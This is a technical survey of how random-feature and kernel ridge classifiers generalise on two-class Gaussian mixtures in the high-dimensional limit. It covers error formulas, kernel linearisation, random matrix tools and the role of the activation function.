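# Random-feature and kernel models on Gaussian-mixture data: when they generalise in high dimension

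## Two Gaussian classes, random features and the high-dimensional limit

A random-feature model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights while training adjusts only the second. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced it in 2007 as a way to approximate kernel methods, which predict from similarities between pairs of inputs, with less computation. Theorists returned to it around 2018, after several groups had shown that very wide networks can learn while their first-layer weights barely move. The model is also simple enough that, for suitable data, its error on new inputs can be calculated from formulas that become exact as the problem grows large.

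A standard test case for classification is a pair of overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each class. One question is how the error depends on the distance between the clouds, the number of samples, the width of the first layer and the activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input). Another is which arrangements of clouds make such a model fail.

### The two-class mixture

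Each data point has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x made of d numbers:

x = yμ + g

Here μ is a fixed, unknown vector, and g is a noise vector whose d entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. One class is therefore centred at μ and the other at −μ. The signal strength is s = ‖μ‖², the squared distance of a class centre from the origin. As a running example, we take ‖μ‖ = 2, so s = 4.

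Suppose first that somebody tells the learner μ. By Bayes' rule the probability of label y given x is 1/(1 + exp(−2y μ·x)), as Mai and Liao (2019), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, set out for a slightly more general mixture. The best possible guess is therefore the sign of μ·x, and no more complicated rule can improve on it. Now μ·x equals y‖μ‖² plus the noise term μ·g, which is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖μ‖. The guess is wrong when this noise outweighs ‖μ‖² in the wrong direction, which happens when a standard Gaussian variable exceeds ‖μ‖. So

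error with known means = Q(‖μ‖),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. For ‖μ‖ = 1 the error is 15.9%, for the running example ‖μ‖ = 2 it is 2.3%, and for ‖μ‖ = 3 it is 0.13%.

The same calculation works for any linear rule, meaning one that guesses the sign of β·x for some vector β. Its error is Q(‖μ‖ cos θ), where θ is the angle between β and μ. The length of β doesn't matter, so any error above the 2.3% comes from β not pointing in the same direction as μ.

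Real images are not Gaussian clouds, but *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) cites two findings in favour of the Gaussian-mixture assumption. The features in the last layers of deep networks tend to collapse into well-separated clusters, which the final layer divides linearly. Synthetic images from generative adversarial networks also behave like Gaussian mixtures. Neither finding is specific to two clouds with identical round noise, so they support the two-class mixture only as a reasonable first case.

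### Why samples, dimensions and features grow together

Classical statistics holds the dimension d fixed and lets the number of samples n go to infinity. In that limit the learner recovers μ exactly. Mai and Liao point out that logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis then both reach the known-means error, so the limit does not show which classifier is better.

A simple estimator shows where the interesting regime lies. Multiply each training input by its label and take the average. The result is μ plus a noise vector whose squared length is about d/n, so the angle between the estimate and μ satisfies

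cos²θ = s / (s + d/n).

The angle goes to zero if n is much larger than d, and the estimate is nearly all noise if n is much smaller. The error settles between these extremes only when n and d are comparable. In the running example it is 7.9% for n = d/4, 3.7% for n = d and 2.7% for n = 3d. Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, proved that when μ is equally likely to point in any direction, no method that learns from n labelled samples has a lower error in this limit. These figures are therefore lower bounds on the error of a random-feature model of any width.

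The number of features N has to grow as well. A model with N adjustable output weights can in general fit n labels exactly once N reaches n, the interpolation threshold. Near this threshold, the test error can rise to a peak and then fall again (the "double descent" of later results). Sending N to infinity first removes the width from the formulas, so they no longer describe the threshold or the peak. The proportional limit retains both by sending n, d and N to infinity together while the ratios n/d and N/d stay fixed.

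The limit also makes the mathematics easier. Liao and Couillet (2017), in *A Large Dimensional Analysis of Least Squares Support Vector Machines*, observe that a large dimension provides a second source of averaging besides the number of samples, so key quantities stop depending on the particular draw of the data. The sizes do not have to be enormous. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, simulated a regression problem with d = 200 and n = 600 and found that training and test errors already matched the predictions for infinite size.

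Liao and Couillet argue that ‖μ‖ should stay of order 1 as d grows. If the distance between the class means grows with the dimension, the error of every sensible method goes to zero. If the distance shrinks to zero and the classes have the same covariance, classification becomes impossible. Both statements agree with the formula above, since ‖μ‖ cos θ goes to infinity in the first case and to zero in the second.

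When the separation is of order 1, the distance between two inputs reveals almost nothing about whether they share a class. For example, with d = 1000 and ‖μ‖ = 2, the average squared distance is 2000 for two inputs from the same class and 2016 for two from opposite classes, with a standard deviation of about 89 in each case. Yet a classifier that uses the true μ misclassifies only 2.3% of inputs. Any method that works from similarities therefore has to pool many weak comparisons to classify well.

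### Ridge regression on random features

To build the model, draw N weight vectors w₁, …, w_N, each with d independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d. With this choice w·x has a variance close to 1, so the activation function σ receives inputs of a sensible size. The random features of x are the numbers σ(wᵢ·x), and the model's output is

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x).

Ridge regression fits the output weights aᵢ by minimising the sum of (y − f(x))² over the training set plus a penalty λ Σᵢ aᵢ², where λ is the ridge parameter. The predicted class of a new input is the sign of f(x).

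Fitting the labels ±1 by least squares may look like a crude way to classify. On the raw inputs, though, it gives the same decisions as linear discriminant analysis. Mai and Liao also proved that, with a well-chosen λ, the square loss has the lowest error on this mixture among a broad class of smooth convex losses that includes the logistic one. Their proof covers linear classifiers on raw inputs and does not extend to random features by itself, but it removes the main reason for suspicion. The square loss has the further advantage of an explicit solution. Collect the similarities between training inputs in an n × n matrix K with entries

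Kⱼₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(wᵢ·xⱼ) σ(wᵢ·xₖ),

and let k(x) be the list of similarities between a new input x and the n training inputs. Then f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y, where y now stands for the list of training labels.

Each similarity is an average over N random weight vectors. As N goes to infinity with the data held fixed, this average converges to its expectation over w by the law of large numbers. The model then becomes kernel ridge regression, which uses the same formula with a fixed similarity function, the kernel. *On the Spectrum of Random Features Maps of High Dimensional Data* (Liao and Couillet, 2018) gives the kernel in closed form for the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(t) = max(t, 0). For inputs of length √d, it depends only on the cosine c of the angle between them and equals (c·arccos(−c) + √(1 − c²))/2π.

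Letting N/d grow in a formula from the proportional limit also leads to the kernel, as Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021) do in *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*. They caution that performance depends on the smaller of N and n, so extra width cannot make up for too few samples.

For classification, "test error" means the share of new inputs that the model misclassifies. For regression, where the target is a number, it means the mean squared error. The measure of difficulty in the regression results is a signal-to-noise ratio ρ, which is the variance of the target's linear part divided by the combined variance of its nonlinear part and the label noise. This ratio differs from the signal strength s.

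### Lazy training

A first-order Taylor expansion connects random-feature and kernel models to networks that train all their weights. It approximates the network's output by the constant and linear terms in the weights, expanded around their starting values. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training lazy when gradient descent on the network stays close to gradient descent on this approximation until training stops. The weights then barely move, and the network acts as a fixed kernel method.

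The linear approximation of a two-layer network has two groups of features. Changes to the output weights give the random features σ(w·x), and changes to the first-layer weights give σ′(w·x)x. The random-feature model keeps only the first group. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, regard it as a particularly simple linearised network. They expect a model using the second group to behave similarly when both models have the same number of parameters, and say that their analysis partly confirms this. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, describe lazy networks of finite width as random-feature approximations to the kernel of an infinitely wide network.

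Whether a wide network is lazy depends on the factor in front of the sum over its units. Chizat and colleagues show that a two-layer network becomes lazy as its width N grows if N times this factor goes to infinity, as it does for a factor of 1/√N. With a factor of 1/N, this product stays at 1, and the first-layer weights can change substantially at any width. Chizat and colleagues also found that convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse when trained in the lazy regime, which led them to doubt that laziness explains the practical success of deep learning. An exact formula for random features is therefore evidence about wide networks under one scaling, which is probably not the one that matters most in practice.

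### What an activation function passes on

In the proportional limit an activation function enters the error formulas through very few numbers. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, define them with a standard Gaussian variable G:

μ₀ = E[σ(G)], μ₁ = E[Gσ(G)], μ⋆² = E[σ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

σ(G) is the sum of a constant μ₀, a linear part μ₁G and a remainder that is uncorrelated with both and has variance μ⋆². The linear weight μ₁² measures how much of the variance of σ(G) comes from the part that is linear in the input, and the nonlinear weight μ⋆² measures the rest.

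For ReLU, E[Gσ(G)] and E[σ(G)²] both equal 1/2 because the Gaussian is symmetric about zero. The mean E[σ(G)] is 1/√(2π), whose square is 0.159, so μ⋆² = 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 = 0.091. Similar integrals give the values for the absolute value and for the error function erf, a smooth S-shaped curve.

| Activation σ(t) | μ₀ | μ₁² | μ⋆² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, max(t, 0) | 0.399 | 0.25 | 0.091 |
| erf(t) | 0 | 0.424 | 0.040 |
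| \|t\| | 0.798 | 0 | 0.363 |

The ReLU kernel shows why these numbers are enough. Two different inputs in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, so their cosine c is close to 0 and the kernel is approximately 0.159 + 0.25c, which is μ₀² + μ₁²c. When an input is compared with itself, c = 1 and the kernel equals 0.5, while the linear approximation gives 0.409. The difference, 0.091, is μ⋆². It appears almost entirely on the diagonal of the kernel matrix, where the ridge parameter λ is also added. The nonlinear part of the activation therefore acts as additional regularisation, which Misiakiewicz and Montanari call self-induced. Hu and Lu describe the same effect at finite width, where a feature σ(w·x) behaves like μ₀ + μ₁w·x + μ⋆z, with z independent Gaussian noise. This replacement is known as Gaussian equivalence.

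The zero in the last row of the table has a drastic consequence. The features |w·x| are the same for x and for −x, and changing the sign of an input from one class of the mixture gives an input with exactly the distribution of the other class. The two classes therefore have identically distributed features, and no classifier built on them can beat a coin toss, whatever N, n or ‖μ‖ may be. (Liao and Couillet's 2018 paper sorts activations by related coefficients, d₀, d₁ and d₂, which also cover classes that differ in covariance.)

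### Tools from random matrix theory

The error formulas come from random matrix theory, which Liao and Mahoney (2025) review in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*. With n = d inputs and μ = 0, the n × n matrix of inner products xⱼ·xₖ/d equals the identity on average, and the identity's eigenvalues are all 1. In an actual draw, however, the eigenvalues spread over the whole interval from 0 to 4, and their histogram approaches a fixed curve as d grows. This continuous spread is called the *bulk*.

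When ‖μ‖ = 2, the bulk stays where it was, but one eigenvalue, called an *isolated eigenvalue*, moves out to 6.25. Its eigenvector has one entry per sample, and the entries have a correlation of about 0.87 with the labels, up to an overall sign. The matrix as a whole therefore shows the class structure, even though no single pair of points does. With n = d, the isolated eigenvalue appears only when ‖μ‖ exceeds 1. Lelarge and Miolane find that unsupervised methods fail below this same threshold.

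The *resolvent* of a matrix K is the inverse (K − zI)⁻¹, where z is a number that is not an eigenvalue of K. Setting z = −λ gives the inverse in the ridge formula above, so the resolvent appears throughout this theory. For instance, the training residuals are λ(K + λI)⁻¹y, and the training error is their mean square. The trace of the resolvent encodes only the eigenvalues of K. A theory of classification needs the full resolvent because it also encodes the eigenvectors, which contain information about the labels.

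A *deterministic equivalent* is a non-random matrix that can replace a random one in the limit, provided that one only asks for scalar summaries such as traces. As Liao and Mahoney stress, the random matrix itself does not settle down as it grows, but such summaries of it do. Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, found the equivalent for random features. Let F be the matrix of inner products between the samples' feature vectors, divided by n, and let K∞ be the kernel matrix for infinite width. Then

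(F + λI)⁻¹ can be replaced by ((N/n) K∞/(1 + δ) + λI)⁻¹,

where δ is the positive number that equals 1/n times the trace of K∞ multiplied by the matrix on the right. A finite width thus shrinks the kernel by a factor of 1 + δ, which has the same effect on the classifier as raising the ridge parameter by that factor. The correction fades as the model widens. With ten features per sample, δ is at most 1/9.

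### Notation

Authors in this field use the same letters for different quantities. N is the number of samples in some papers and the number of features in others, and P is the number of features in Refinetti and colleagues but the number of samples in Atanasov and colleagues. The table translates the main conventions into one notation, with n samples, d input dimensions and N features.

| Work | n | d | N | Data, compared with x = yμ + g |
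|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louart and colleagues | T | p | n | data matrix of bounded norm, roughly x/√d |
| Liao and Couillet, 2017 | n | p | – | means μ₁ and μ₂, with ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖ = 2‖μ‖ |
| Liao and Couillet, 2018 | T | p | n | inputs x/√d |
| Mai and Liao | n | p | – | same means, general covariance |
| Lelarge and Miolane | N | D | – | centres of length 1, noise level σ, so ‖μ‖ = 1/σ |
| Refinetti and colleagues | N | D | P | four clouds, two per class, that no straight line separates; centres of length 1, noise level σ |
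| Mei and Montanari | n | d | N | no classes; inputs on a sphere of radius √d |
| Hu and Lu | n | d | p | no classes; Gaussian inputs; μ₂ in place of μ⋆ |

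## Kernel classifiers on two Gaussian classes, 2010 to 2017

Error analysis of kernel classifiers starts from the kernel matrix, the n × n table of similarities between training inputs. In high dimension, a smooth nonlinear kernel produces nearly the same matrix as a linear one, apart from a few simple corrections. El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, proved this for data without classes. By 2017 Liao and Couillet had used this result to derive an error formula for two Gaussian classes.

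### Why a smooth kernel becomes almost linear

Many kernels depend only on the distance between two inputs. With f now standing for the kernel function,

Kᵢⱼ = f(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/d).

The usual example is the Gaussian kernel f(t) = exp(−t/(2σ²)), where σ sets the width. In the earlier example with d = 1000 and ‖μ‖ = 2, the squared distances divided by d average 2.000 within a class and 2.016 across classes, with a standard deviation of 0.089. As d grows, the standard deviation shrinks like 1/√d and the gap between the two averages shrinks like 1/d. The normalised squared distance between every pair of inputs therefore converges to the same value τ, which is twice the average noise variance per coordinate (here, τ = 2). Couillet and Benaych-Georges (2015), in *Kernel spectral clustering of large dimensional data*, point out that this convergence holds for all pairs at once, meaning that even the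 largest deviation from τ goes to zero.

Off the diagonal, then, only the behaviour of f near τ matters, and a Taylor expansion captures it. Let ψᵢ = ‖xᵢ‖²/d − τ/2, the deviation of an input's normalised squared length from its typical value. Then

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/d = τ + ψᵢ + ψⱼ − 2xᵢ·xⱼ/d,

and to first order, for i ≠ j,

Kᵢⱼ ≈ f(τ) + f′(τ)(ψᵢ + ψⱼ) − 2f′(τ) xᵢ·xⱼ/d.

The first term is the same for every pair, and each ψ term depends on the length of a single input. Only the last term depends on both inputs together, and it is linear in each of them. For the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, f(2) = 0.368 and f′(2) = −0.184. Similarities in the example therefore average about 0.368 within a class and 0.365 across classes, with a standard deviation of 0.016.

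The second-order term is harder. Each entry is of order 1/d, but there are n² of them, and entries that share a sign can add up to a matrix as large as the linear part. El Karoui splits the squared inner products (xᵢ·xⱼ/d)² into their mean and their fluctuations. The mean contributes a constant matrix that must stay in the approximation. The fluctuations have no common direction, and their effect on every eigenvalue vanishes. El Karoui proves this by bounding the trace of the fourth power of the fluctuation matrix, because the sum of the squared fluctuations over all n² entries does not go to zero. The third-order term then drops out of the approximation.

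The diagonal needs a separate correction. Its entries all equal f(0), whereas the linear approximation gives f(τ) − τf′(τ). The approximation therefore includes the identity matrix multiplied by

f(0) − f(τ) + τf′(τ),

which is 0.264 for the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1. It acts like extra ridge regularisation, just as the nonlinear weight μ⋆² of an activation does. For kernels of the form f(xᵢ·xⱼ/d) and inputs with unit variance, El Karoui's correction is f(1) − f(0) − f′(0), which for the ReLU kernel equals μ⋆².

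The approximation holds in operator norm, meaning that the largest singular value of the difference between the two matrices goes to zero. Every eigenvalue of the kernel matrix therefore approaches its counterpart in the linearised matrix. So do the eigenvectors of isolated eigenvalues, which can contain the class structure. The result also covers non-Gaussian inputs if they are linear transformations of vectors with independent entries, and those entries have slightly more than five finite moments. For a broader family of distributions, which includes uniform samples from certain curved surfaces, El Karoui proves only that the histograms of eigenvalues agree, and a histogram of n eigenvalues is too coarse to show a single isolated one.

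Dividing the squared distance by d is essential because otherwise the off-diagonal entries of the Gaussian kernel matrix vanish exponentially fast and the matrix tends to the identity, so that each input is similar only to itself. El Karoui also has doubts about the data model, because its vectors lie close to a sphere and are almost orthogonal to one another, and real datasets may not share this geometry. In a fixed low dimension, by contrast, the leading eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, divided by n, approach those of an integral operator that depends on the whole shape of the kernel.

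### Adding classes

Couillet and Benaych-Georges extended the linearisation to mixtures of several Gaussian classes. They studied spectral clustering, an unsupervised method that groups the data using the leading eigenvectors of a rescaled kernel matrix. They assumed that the distances between class means stay of order 1. The class covariances may also differ, but their traces differ by at most order √d.

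In the limit, the rescaled matrix is a standard random matrix plus a small-rank matrix that contains the class structure. The kernel affects this limit only through f(τ), f′(τ) and f″(τ), apart from a uniform shift of the eigenvalues. Differences in means disappear from the small-rank matrix if f′(τ) = 0, differences in the shape of the covariances disappear if f″(τ) = 0, and differences in total variance disappear if 5f′(τ)/(8f(τ)) = f″(τ)/(2f′(τ)). Two kernels with the same f(τ), f′(τ) and f″(τ) therefore cluster equally well. A kernel does not have to decrease with distance, since inputs from the same class are often farther apart than inputs from different classes.

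These results assume a weak signal. *Asymptotic analysis of the Gaussian kernel matrix for partially noisy data* (Aishima, 2026) studies a fixed number of inputs that consist of noise plus a signal whose length grows like √d. Squared distances between such signals do not vanish after division by d, so the Gaussian kernel remains fully nonlinear in them. Independent noise on every input multiplies all off-diagonal similarities by the same constant, e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 for unit noise and σ = 1. The eigenvectors of the noisy matrix then converge to those of the noise-free one, while the eigenvalues need a correction. However, two Gaussian classes with centres that far apart would be trivial to separate, so the linear approximation still holds for classification problems with a nonzero limiting error.

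### The least-squares support vector machine

A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. Its least-squares version, which Suykens and Vandewalle introduced in 1999, fits the labels ±1 by penalised least squares instead, so that training only requires solving a linear system. It is kernel ridge regression with an added intercept b. Its output for a new input x is

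h(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ f(‖x − xⱼ‖²/d) + b, with α = (K + (n/γ)I)⁻¹(y − b1),

where 1 is the vector of ones and γ is a constant that sets the weight of the training errors. In the earlier notation, the ridge parameter is λ = n/γ.

Liao and Couillet allow the classes to differ in size, mean and covariance. Write p₊ and p₋ for the classes' shares of the training set, C₊ and C₋ for their covariances, and Δ for the difference between their means. Liao and Couillet prove that, for a new input from either class, h(x) behaves like a Gaussian variable. With all derivatives taken at τ, its means for the two classes are

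E₊ = p₊ − p₋ + 2p₋²p₊γD,

E₋ = p₊ − p₋ − 2p₋p₊²γD,

where D collects the differences between the classes:

D = −(2f′/d)‖Δ‖² + (f″/d²)(tr(C₊ − C₋))² + (2f″/d²) tr((C₊ − C₋)²).

The variance for an input from class a, where a is + or −, is Varₐ = 8γ²p₊²p₋²(V₁ + V₂ + V₃), with

V₁ = (f″²/d⁴)(tr(C₊ − C₋))² tr(Cₐ²),

V₂ = (2f′²/d²) ΔᵀCₐΔ,

V₃ = (2f′²/(nd²)) (tr(C₊Cₐ)/p₊ + tr(C₋Cₐ)/p₋).

V₁ comes from the random length of the new input, which affects the output only if the classes differ in total variance. V₂ comes from the new input's noise along the line between the means. V₃ comes from the noise in the training set and becomes negligible when n is much larger than d.

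If the classifier chooses the positive class whenever h(x) exceeds a threshold ξ, its limiting error rates are

Q((E₊ − ξ)/√Var₊) for the positive class and Q((ξ − E₋)/√Var₋) for the negative class.

The original papers contain two slips in these formulas. The 2017 text defines Q with a factor 1/(2π) where the Gaussian density needs 1/√(2π). The short conference version, Liao and Couillet (2016), in *Random Matrices Meet Machine Learning*, has the same error and also has 4f″ in the last term of D, where the later derivation gives 2f″.

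In the proof, Liao and Couillet substitute the linearised kernel into the formula for h(x) and expand the inverse matrix. The expansion works because n/γ grows with n, while the part of K that distinguishes the inputs has eigenvalues of order 1. To leading order, αⱼ = γ(yⱼ − ȳ)/n, where ȳ is the average label. All training inputs in a class thus receive the same weight, and the classifier compares the average similarity of x to one class with its average similarity to the other. The difference is of order 1/n, so they must carry the expansion to that order.

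### The formula for two round, balanced classes

For the two-class mixture, C₊ = C₋ = I, p₊ = p₋ = 1/2 and ‖Δ‖² = 4s. The terms with f″ vanish, and D = −8f′(τ)s/d. If f′(τ) is negative, the means of h(x) are ±2γ|f′(τ)|s/d, and its standard deviation is 2γ|f′(τ)|√(s + d/n)/d for both classes. In the ratio of the two, γ, f′(τ) and the factor 1/d cancel, which leaves

error = Q(s/√(s + d/n)).

In the running example with s = 4 and n = 2d, the error is 3.0%, compared with 2.3% when the means are known.

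The simple average of labelled inputs has exactly the same error. With equal weights within each class, the only part of the linearised kernel that helps to distinguish the classes is

−(2γf′(τ)/d) x·((1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ),

and this is a positive multiple of the averaging rule when f′(τ) < 0. On this mixture the Gaussian kernel, whatever its width, thus does no better and no worse than a plain average of labelled inputs. It could not have done better, since the average already attains the lower bound of Lelarge and Miolane.

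Liao and Couillet were surprised that the formula does not depend on γ, because practitioners usually tune it carefully. With γ fixed, the ridge parameter n/γ is so large that changing γ only rescales the differences in output. They caution that the result may fail when γ changes with n. If γ grew in proportion to n, for example, the ridge parameter would stay fixed and be comparable to the eigenvalues of the linear part of K, so its value would affect the direction of the classifier. The formula therefore describes heavily regularised kernel regression, and the finding that γ has no effect does not extend to models that nearly fit their training labels.

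### Classes of unequal size

The usual rule predicts the sign of h(x). With classes of unequal size this fails badly, because the means of h(x) for the two classes are both close to p₊ − p₋ and differ only by order 1/n. In a simulation by Liao and Couillet with n = 256, d = 512 and a quarter of the training inputs in the negative class, the outputs for both classes lay close to 0.5, so the sign rule assigned every input to the larger class.

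One remedy is to move the threshold to about p₊ − p₋, which earlier Bayesian work on these classifiers had already recommended. Another is to train with the labels 1/p₊ and −1/p₋, which sum to zero over the training set. The two remedies are equivalent, since the relabelled classifier's output equals (h(x) − (p₊ − p₋))/(2p₊p₋). Zero is not quite the right threshold after relabelling, because the two means become p₋γD and −p₊γD, which are not symmetric about zero.

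A better threshold removes only part of the error caused by imbalance. For round classes and a threshold midway between E₊ and E₋, the formulas give an error of Q(s/√(s + d/(4p₊p₋n))) in each class. Imbalance thus reduces the effective sample size from n to 4p₊p₋n. With s = 4 and n = 2d, the error is 8.0% when one training input in 32 comes from the smaller class, compared with 3.0% when the classes are balanced.

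### Which kernels work

The kernel starts to matter once the covariances differ. In D, −f′(τ) multiplies a squared difference in means and f″(τ) multiplies squared differences in covariance. The derivatives enter the variance only as squares, so their signs do not affect it. Liao and Couillet conclude that a good kernel has f(τ) > 0, f′(τ) < 0 and f″(τ) > 0, because the last two conditions make the contributions to D add up instead of cancelling. If the covariances are equal and f′(τ) is positive, the classifier orders the classes in reverse and its error exceeds one half.

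The Gaussian kernel meets these conditions at every width, which may help explain why it tends to work without much tuning. Polynomial kernels meet them only for some coefficients. In simulations with n = 256 and d = 512, the error of a quadratic kernel rose quickly once its derivatives at τ had the wrong signs. Checking a kernel in advance requires τ, which Liao and Couillet estimate as twice the average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²/d over the training set, where x̄ is the mean input.

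Setting f′(τ) = 0 removes the means from both D and the variance. In one simulation, raising ‖Δ‖² from 0 to 18 left the distribution of outputs almost unchanged. Like the absolute-value activation, such a kernel is useless for the two-class mixture.

Such a kernel can separate classes very well when their covariances differ in shape. If C₊ and C₋ have equal traces and f″(τ) is positive, all three variance terms vanish while D stays positive, so the error goes to zero. The remaining part of the kernel is the squared inner product (x·xⱼ)²/d². Its average over a class measures how well x fits that class's covariance, and the noise in this average becomes negligible relative to the signal.

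Liao and Couillet tested this with n = 4d and two classes with equal means, one with identity covariance and the other with covariance entries 0.4 to the power |i − j|. The measured error came closer to the theoretical curve when they doubled n and d. On the same problem, their formulas give an error of 46% for the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, and still about 18% for a much narrower one with σ² = 0.1. When the means are equal, the linear term adds noise from the training set but no information.

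In the journal version, Liao and Couillet show that covariance differences of order 1/√d already matter for a test that knows both distributions. The difference in this example does not shrink with d, so the two classes are perfectly separable in the limit, yet a heavily regularised Gaussian kernel can do little better than guessing.

### The test on handwritten digits

Liao and Couillet also compared their formulas with results on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits (d = 784). They trained a Gaussian-kernel classifier on 256 images of the digits 8 and 9 and applied it to another 256. The theory requires the mean and covariance of each class, which they estimated from all 11,800 images of the two digits. The histograms of h(x) were close to the predicted Gaussian curves, with and without Gaussian noise added to the images. In the journal version, they report a similarly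 close match on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

Pixel values are plainly not Gaussian, so the agreement suggests that this classifier depends on little more than the mean and covariance of each class. It is weaker evidence that the images themselves are approximately Gaussian, because the output h(x) is close to a weighted sum over hundreds of pixels, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution for many kinds of input.

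The digits also test only part of the theory. D depends on three differences between the classes, which the table shows with the covariance terms scaled to be comparable with the difference in means.

| Difference between digits 8 and 9 | Original images | With added noise |
|---|---|---|
| ‖Δ‖² | 251 | 96 |
| (tr(C₊ − C₋))²/d | 19 | 3 |
| tr((C₊ − C₋)²)/d | 30 | 5 |

The difference in means dominates here, and the formulas predict that the choice of kernel then hardly matters. The error did hardly change with σ once σ² was well above zero, so the predictions about f″ and covariance shape went largely untested. A squared distance of 251 is hardly "of order 1" when d = 784, so the formulas seem to work even with some departure from their assumptions.

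The match does not hold for every dataset, either. In 2016, Liao and Couillet found good agreement for the digits 1 and 7 with 128 training images, and almost perfect agreement after adding Gaussian noise, which makes the data more Gaussian. They reported in the same paper that other practical datasets sometimes showed larger discrepancies. They thought the likely causes were the Gaussian assumption and values of n and d too small for the limit to be accurate.

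## Random features and the choice of activation function, 2017 to 2018

The user of a kernel classifier picks the similarity function directly, whereas in a random-feature model the activation function determines it and the finite number of features adds noise. In 2017 two groups worked out how this noise changes the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. In 2018 Liao and Couillet found which properties of the activation matter when the data come from Gaussian classes.

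### Eigenvalues at finite width

When N and n grow together, each entry of the kernel matrix K still approaches the corresponding entry of its infinite-width limit K∞, but the eigenvalues of K do not approach those of K∞, because the small errors in the n² entries add up.

Pennington and Worah, in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning* (2017), solved the case of pure noise, with Gaussian inputs, no classes and an activation with μ₀ = 0. They used the method of moments. The average k-th power of the eigenvalues equals a normalised trace of the k-th power of the matrix, and this trace expands into a sum over closed chains of samples and features. Most chains contribute nothing in the limit. Counting the others, and computing a Gaussian integral for each, gives every moment and hence the histogram. The result is an equation for an auxiliary quantity P,

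P = 1 + μ⋆²tAB + μ₁²tAB/(1 − μ₁²tAB),

with A = 1 + (P − 1)d/n, B = 1 + (P − 1)d/N and t = N/(dz). The average of 1/(z − eigenvalue) over the N × N matrix of inner products between features, divided by n, is then (d/(Nz))P + (1 − d/N)/z. Without its fractions, the equation for P has degree four. The activation enters only through its linear and nonlinear weights, and if μ₁ = 0 the histogram is the one that a matrix of independent noise would give.

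Pennington and Worah applied this to memorisation, in which a model fits random targets of unit variance to random inputs. With a nonlinear activation and no ridge penalty, the training error is 1 − N/n up to the interpolation threshold and zero beyond it. With a linear activation, the error cannot fall below 1 − d/n, because the features span at most d dimensions. At a given penalty, activations with a small μ₁² relative to μ⋆² give a lower training error.

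They suggested that activations with μ₁ = 0 deserve attention, partly because such a layer with N = d leaves the histogram of the data's eigenvalues unchanged, which might speed up training. This advice is doubtful for classification, because the histogram stays the same only as a result of the features behaving like independent noise, and on the two-class mixture such features no longer contain the class means.

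Louart and colleagues took the data matrix as given instead of random, which allows for classes. They write K as a sum of N terms, one for each feature, and ask what happens to the resolvent when one term is removed. The answer involves a quadratic form in that feature's values on the n samples. These values depend on one another, so the usual arguments for independent entries fail. However, they are smooth functions of a single Gaussian weight vector, and this is enough to make the quadratic form settle at a fixed number δ. Each feature's contribution is then divided by 1 + δ. For any complex number z with positive imaginary part,

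Q(z) = (K∞/(1 + δ(z)) − zI)⁻¹, with δ(z) = (1/N) tr(K∞Q(z)),

and Q(z) can replace the resolvent of K. This is the earlier equation for δ, rescaled and with −λ replaced by z. To draw the histogram, one solves for δ just above each point of the real axis, computes tr Q(z)/n and divides its imaginary part by π.

In the simplest case K∞ is the identity, and all its eigenvalues are 1. With ten features per sample, the eigenvalues of K given by the equation spread from 0.47 to 1.73. With one feature per sample, they spread from 0 to 4.

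The same equation gives the interpolation threshold, N = n. As the ridge parameter λ goes to zero with N > n and K∞ invertible, δ tends to n/(N − n). This limit is 1 for N = 2n, 10 for N = 1.1n and infinite at N = n. For N < n, δ grows like 1/λ.

Louart and colleagues also proved a formula for the training error. In this formula, the part of the labels along each eigenvector of K∞ is multiplied by a factor that is smaller for larger eigenvalues, so the model fits labels well when they line up with the leading eigenvectors. They derived a formula for the test error but did not prove it, and stated it as a conjecture. It matched simulations on the MNIST digits 7 and 9 with N = 512 and n = 1024. In another experiment, with ReLU features and N between 256 and 4096, the ridge parameter mattered less as N grew, but too small a value seriously harmed performance for N ≤ n.

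### The averaged kernel on a Gaussian mixture

All these formulas depend on K∞. In 2018 Liao and Couillet computed it for a mixture in which class a has mean μₐ and covariance Cₐ. Their theorem uses τ = tr C/d, where C is the average covariance. This τ is half the one used for the distance-based kernels, and it equals 1 for the two-class mixture. They also centre the kernel, which is equivalent to subtracting each feature's average over the samples, so adding a constant to the activation has no effect.

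Up to this centring, the entry for input i from class a and input j from class b is approximately

(K∞)ᵢⱼ ≈ d₁ xᵢ·xⱼ/d + d₂(ψᵢψⱼ + 2 tr(CₐC_b)/d²),

with an extra d₀ when i = j. As before, ψᵢ is the deviation of the normalised squared length ‖xᵢ‖²/d from its typical value. As in El Karoui's linearisation, the operator norm of the error goes to zero. The d₁ term is the linear Gram matrix and contains the class means. The d₂ term contains the covariances, through the lengths of the inputs and through the overlap tr(CₐC_b), and d₀ acts like a ridge penalty.

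The coefficients are averages of derivatives, whereas the linearisation of a distance-based kernel uses derivatives at one point. Liao and Mahoney explain that the projection w·x, unlike a normalised distance, stays random however large d becomes, so the best linear fit must average over the projection's Gaussian distribution. For example, tanh has slope 1 at zero but an average slope of 0.606.

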